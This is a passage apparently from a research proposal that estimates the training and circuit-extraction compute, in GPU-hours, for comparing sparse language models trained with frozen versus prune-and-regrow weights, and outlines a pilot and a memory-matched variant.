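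A laboratory could manage the compute, though it is not trivial. Sheng and Fu's models have the same depth and width as Gao and colleagues' usual ones, and about 416 million parameters, counting zeros. Training one on 5 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 9 hours, plus the time for top-k selection, which Gao and colleagues found significant. Six arms at four densities with four seeds each make 96 models. With shared annealing, training them would take about 700 GPU-hours, or 2,100 with 12 seeds. Using all 35 billion tokens in Gao and colleagues' dataset would take seven times as long.

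Extraction could take far more compute than training. With 256 tuning attempts for each of 20 tasks, 96 models need about 490,000 attempts. If each attempt takes 1,000 steps at the batch size and maximum sequence length that Gao and colleagues used, the total is around 19,000 GPU-hours. Shorter prompts or fewer attempts would reduce this, but every arm would need the same number of attempts.

A pilot with the replication's small models and three tasks would take much less compute than the main experiment. The frozen and regrowth branches should come first, since comparing them isolates the effect of churn and they share half their training. The pilot would also measure how much circuit size varies between seeds, which determines how many full-size models the main experiment needs.

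A fair test could also match models on memory instead of width, which would take a second set of runs. Prune-and-regrow training can store gradients and optimiser averages for only the active weights, so the same memory could hold a wider model, and width improves the frontier. Even if regrowth had no effect on circuits at equal width, it might still give smaller circuits for the same memory.
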